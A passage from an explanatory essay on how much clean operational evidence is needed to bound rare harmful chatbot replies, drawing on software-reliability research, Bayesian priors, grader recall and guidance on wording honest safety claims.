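Drawing the million messages at random from the service's billion would almost remove the correction for clustering. The final bound would fall from 22 to about 7.5 in a million without any additional grading.

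### From a tolerable rate to a number of messages

Whether 22 in a million is low enough depends on how much harm each event does and how many messages the chatbot answers. An operator can calculate the rate it would tolerate from the number of injuries it would tolerate and an estimate of how often a harmful reply leads to one, which has to come from outside the log. For example, if it would tolerate at most one serious injury every ten days and estimates that 1 harmful reply in 100 leads to one, it can tolerate 10 harmful replies a day. At one billion messages a day, that is a rate of 1 in 100 million.

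In aviation, for example, airliners are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Let T be the tolerable rate, D the design effect, s the grader's recall and k the factor for a change of model. The number of clean messages needed is:

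n = 3 × D × k/(s × T)

With perfect grading, independent messages and no change of model, this is 3/T. With the corrections in the running example, it is about 22/T.

| Tolerable events at one billion messages a day | Tolerable rate | Clean messages needed, no corrections | Clean messages needed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1,000 a day | 1 in a million | 3 million | 22 million |
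| 10 a day | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 2.2 billion |
| 1 a day | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 22 billion |
| 1 a year | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion | 7.9 trillion |

The tolerable rate must refer to the same event that the graders count. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by volume, using several definitions of failure. On its 90 test prompts, the model Gemma failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Those answers count as failures under the medium definition but not under the strict one, which covers only harmful answers. Over a million such prompts, the two definitions differ by about 141,000 incidents.

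An operator should also check whether its chatbot has a realistic chance of meeting the standard. A chatbot whose true rate exactly equals the tolerable rate has only a 5% chance of producing the required clean log. With no corrections, a chatbot ten times safer than the standard would pass 74% of the time, and a 95% chance of passing would require a chatbot almost 60 times safer. The operator could instead decide in advance to allow one harmful event. For a rate of 1 in 100 million, this would require about 470 million messages instead of 300 million, but the chatbot that is ten times safer would then pass 92% of the time.

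Reviewers only have to read the replies to crisis messages, because only those messages, about 0.05% of the total, can lead to the harmful event. A rate of 1 in 100 million messages is therefore 1 in 50,000 crisis messages. With no corrections, 150,000 clean replies to crisis messages would be enough, although software would still have to search 300 million messages to find them.

Kim, Gu and colleagues used this kind of targeting when they tested three language models on many versions of the same school maths problems, with different numbers in each. A few numbers caused most of the failures. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from particular values, such as those that required it to multiply 35 by 43. Sampling the difficult values more often let the researchers estimate the failure rate with up to 156 times fewer answers. However, they could generate every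 version of a problem, whereas an operator cannot list all the ways people express despair.

### The limits of evidence from operation

In the early 1990s, software engineers debated whether any clean record could show that software was safe enough to fly an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

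Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs. Finding just the last bug needed to reach the required reliability would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident in the fix seems to be another long run without failure.

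They also derived the limit with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. This matches the earlier result that, under a uniform prior, a million clean messages give a 50% chance that the next million will be clean. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure.

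This argument applies only in part to chatbots. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than they run in real use. A system with one input a month could meet their standard after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A large chatbot service instead gathers evidence quickly by holding millions of conversations at once. It answers 2.2 billion messages in a little over two days, so lack of time does not prevent anyone from showing a rate below 1 in 100 million.

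Grading is the greater obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a newsletter article looking back on the debate, that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt had then shifted to other things, such as the test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. A chatbot's oracle is its grader. If a grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000, a log of 2.2 billion messages produces 220,000 false alarms for people to read. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of harmful reply, no number of messages will give a bound on how often it occurs.

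For the rarest harms, collecting enough evidence again takes too long. To show that a harm occurs less than once a year, with the corrections in the running example, the operator would need almost 22 years of the service's entire traffic without an event. No model stays in service for that long. But the lowest rate that evidence from operation can support depends on the system and on how much evidence people can realistically collect, so no single limit applies to every system. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although other writers often credit them with one.

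### Adding evidence from design and testing

The usual reply is that engineers also judge software by how they designed it, how they tested it and how well similar products have worked. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini examined how much a good track record adds. If a developer's last n products all met a target, an observer who started with no other knowledge should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successful chatbots, that is 5/6, which leaves a 1 in 6 chance that the fifth will fall short. They concluded that combining a track record with a clean test is better than either alone, but "not a dramatic improvement".

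*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to get more out of prior evidence. An expert gives one judgement, such as 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands, instead of a complete prior. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that judgement. Before any testing, that prior assigns the remaining 1% to software that always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is just over 1%. After only 50 demands without a failure, that chance drops to 5.7 in 10,000. An observer who started from a uniform prior would need more than 1,700 clean demands to reach the same figure.

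In the running example, suppose a team is 99% confident, before seeing the log, that the rate of harmful events is below 1 in 100 million messages. The table shows the worst-case average rate after a million clean messages, assuming the messages are independent and perfectly graded.

| Prior confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 million | Average rate per 100 million messages | Events per day |
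|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.4 | 14 |
| 90% | 4.9 | 49 |
| 50% | 29 | 290 |
| No such judgement (uniform prior) | 100 | 1,000 |

These are averages, so we should compare them with the 1,000 events a day in the last row rather than with 3,000, which is a 95% bound. Even so, the 99% judgement reduces the figure about 70-fold. But a million messages can hardly test that judgement. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, ten times the supposed limit, the log would still be clean 90% of the time. The service would then produce 100 harmful replies a day while the team expected at most 14.

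More clean messages would not bring the estimate below 10 a day either, because the team has not said how far below its limit the rate might be. Bishop and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning some probability to the software being perfect. They find that belief plausible for a very simple system that also has a formal proof that parts of it are correct. It is much harder to defend for a language model, which generates words partly at random and can produce almost any text with some small probability.

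The method also requires a perfect grader and test messages that represent real use. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that failures may well be correlated and that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly. They also stress that a prior can be the worst case for one question and not for another. So the team in the example could not use its figure of 14 events a day to calculate the chance of a month without an event. It would have to find the worst prior for that question separately.

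The team still has to justify its 99%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, finds the method most useful when engineers pair the learned system with a conventional one that can prevent accidents by itself. They can then verify the conventional system rigorously. This approach can work for some chatbot harms. For example, a fixed rule can stop an agent from making any payment that a person has not approved, and programmers can check that rule.

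Nobody can write such a rule against encouraging self-harm. The usual safeguard is a filter, which is another learned model and may fail on the same conversations as the chatbot. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments have found that programs written by separate teams for the same task fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. So an operator whose filter catches 99% of test cases should not divide the chatbot's failure rate by 100.

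When the evidence cannot support a claim, engineers can sometimes rely less on that claim. British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but, as Bishop and colleagues recount, the experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to show this. A review of the whole plant then showed that a limit of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted this figure, and later tests under realistic conditions supported it with high confidence.

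A chatbot operator could similarly pass conversations with users in crisis to trained staff, or limit how many people use a new model at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of the second idea called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases self-driving cars in stages as evidence of safe operation builds up. An operator with no prior evidence would have to keep the stages small. For example, with a uniform prior on the rate of harmful messages, a million clean messages would give a 95% chance that the next 53,000 will also be clean.

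### Wording the claim

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to make explicit claims, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. An honest claim for the running example might read as follows.

> From 1 to 28 September 2026, version 4.1 of our chatbot answered 1,000,000 messages from 50,000 adults who used our consumer app. We graded every reply against our published definition of encouraging self-harm and found no cases. Our grader caught 80 of 100 cases that clinicians had written to test it. If it catches 80% of real cases and messages from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 10.9 per million messages. Allowing for uncertainty in the 80% figure raises this bound to 15.1. About 500 messages came from users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and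 the bound for those messages is 1.2%. We did not review temporary chats or business customers' traffic.

The claim includes the event, the unit, the period, the model version, the traffic, the grader's recall, the bound and the confidence level. Shorter versions are usually flawed because they leave one of these out.

| Faulty claim | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Our chatbot has never encouraged anyone to self-harm." | The log supports an upper bound, not a rate of zero. The grader may have missed cases, and nobody reviewed the rest of the traffic. |
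| "Fewer than 3 in a million replies to users in crisis encourage self-harm." | This bound counts all messages and leaves out the corrections. For users in crisis, it is 1.2%, about 4,000 times as high. |
| "With 95% confidence, version 5 will produce fewer than 11 harmful replies per million messages." | The log contains only version 4.1. With a factor of 2 for the change, the bound is 22, and that factor is an assumption. |

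The operator can legitimately make a forecast for version 5 if they state it separately and give the factor. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* gives a good example of a limited claim. It presents its upper limit alongside a statement that the result is no guarantee for kinds of component outside the test.

### Questions to ask about a published record

A reader should start with the definition of the harmful event, since a bound on the wrong event is useless however low it is. The table lists other questions in order of how much a bad answer would change the bound of 3 in a million. The effects come from the examples in earlier sections.

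| Question | A bad answer | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| How many messages gave the chatbot a chance to do this harm? | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 times as high for those messages |
| Did anyone grade the messages? | No, and users report only 0.1% of harmful replies | 1,000 times as high |
| Which traffic is missing from the log? | A tenth of it, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | At least 33 times as high |
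| Have the model, the users or the tools changed? | Yes, and the forecast is as wrong as the worst one for GPT-5.4 | 21 times as high |
| How many different users wrote the messages? | 50,000, with 20 messages each that all fail or all succeed | 20 times as high |
| What share of harmful events does the review catch? | 13% at most, like the gate that checked the coffee brand's chatbot | At least 8 times as high |
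| Did the company pick this record because it was clean? | Yes, from 100 that it reviewed | 2.5 times as high |
| What is the confidence level? | 90% instead of 95% | 1.3 times as high |

The order can change with the harm. Almost any reply can contain an invented fact, so the number of opportunities matters little for that harm. If the grader cannot recognise the harm at all, recall comes first.

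Published safety results seldom include the counts needed to calculate a rate of harmful outputs. Kaur examined nine documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for clustering. The model card for Claude 2, for instance, reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. One harmful answer to each of the four prompts would be a rate of 0.24% per answer, while five to each would be 1.2%.
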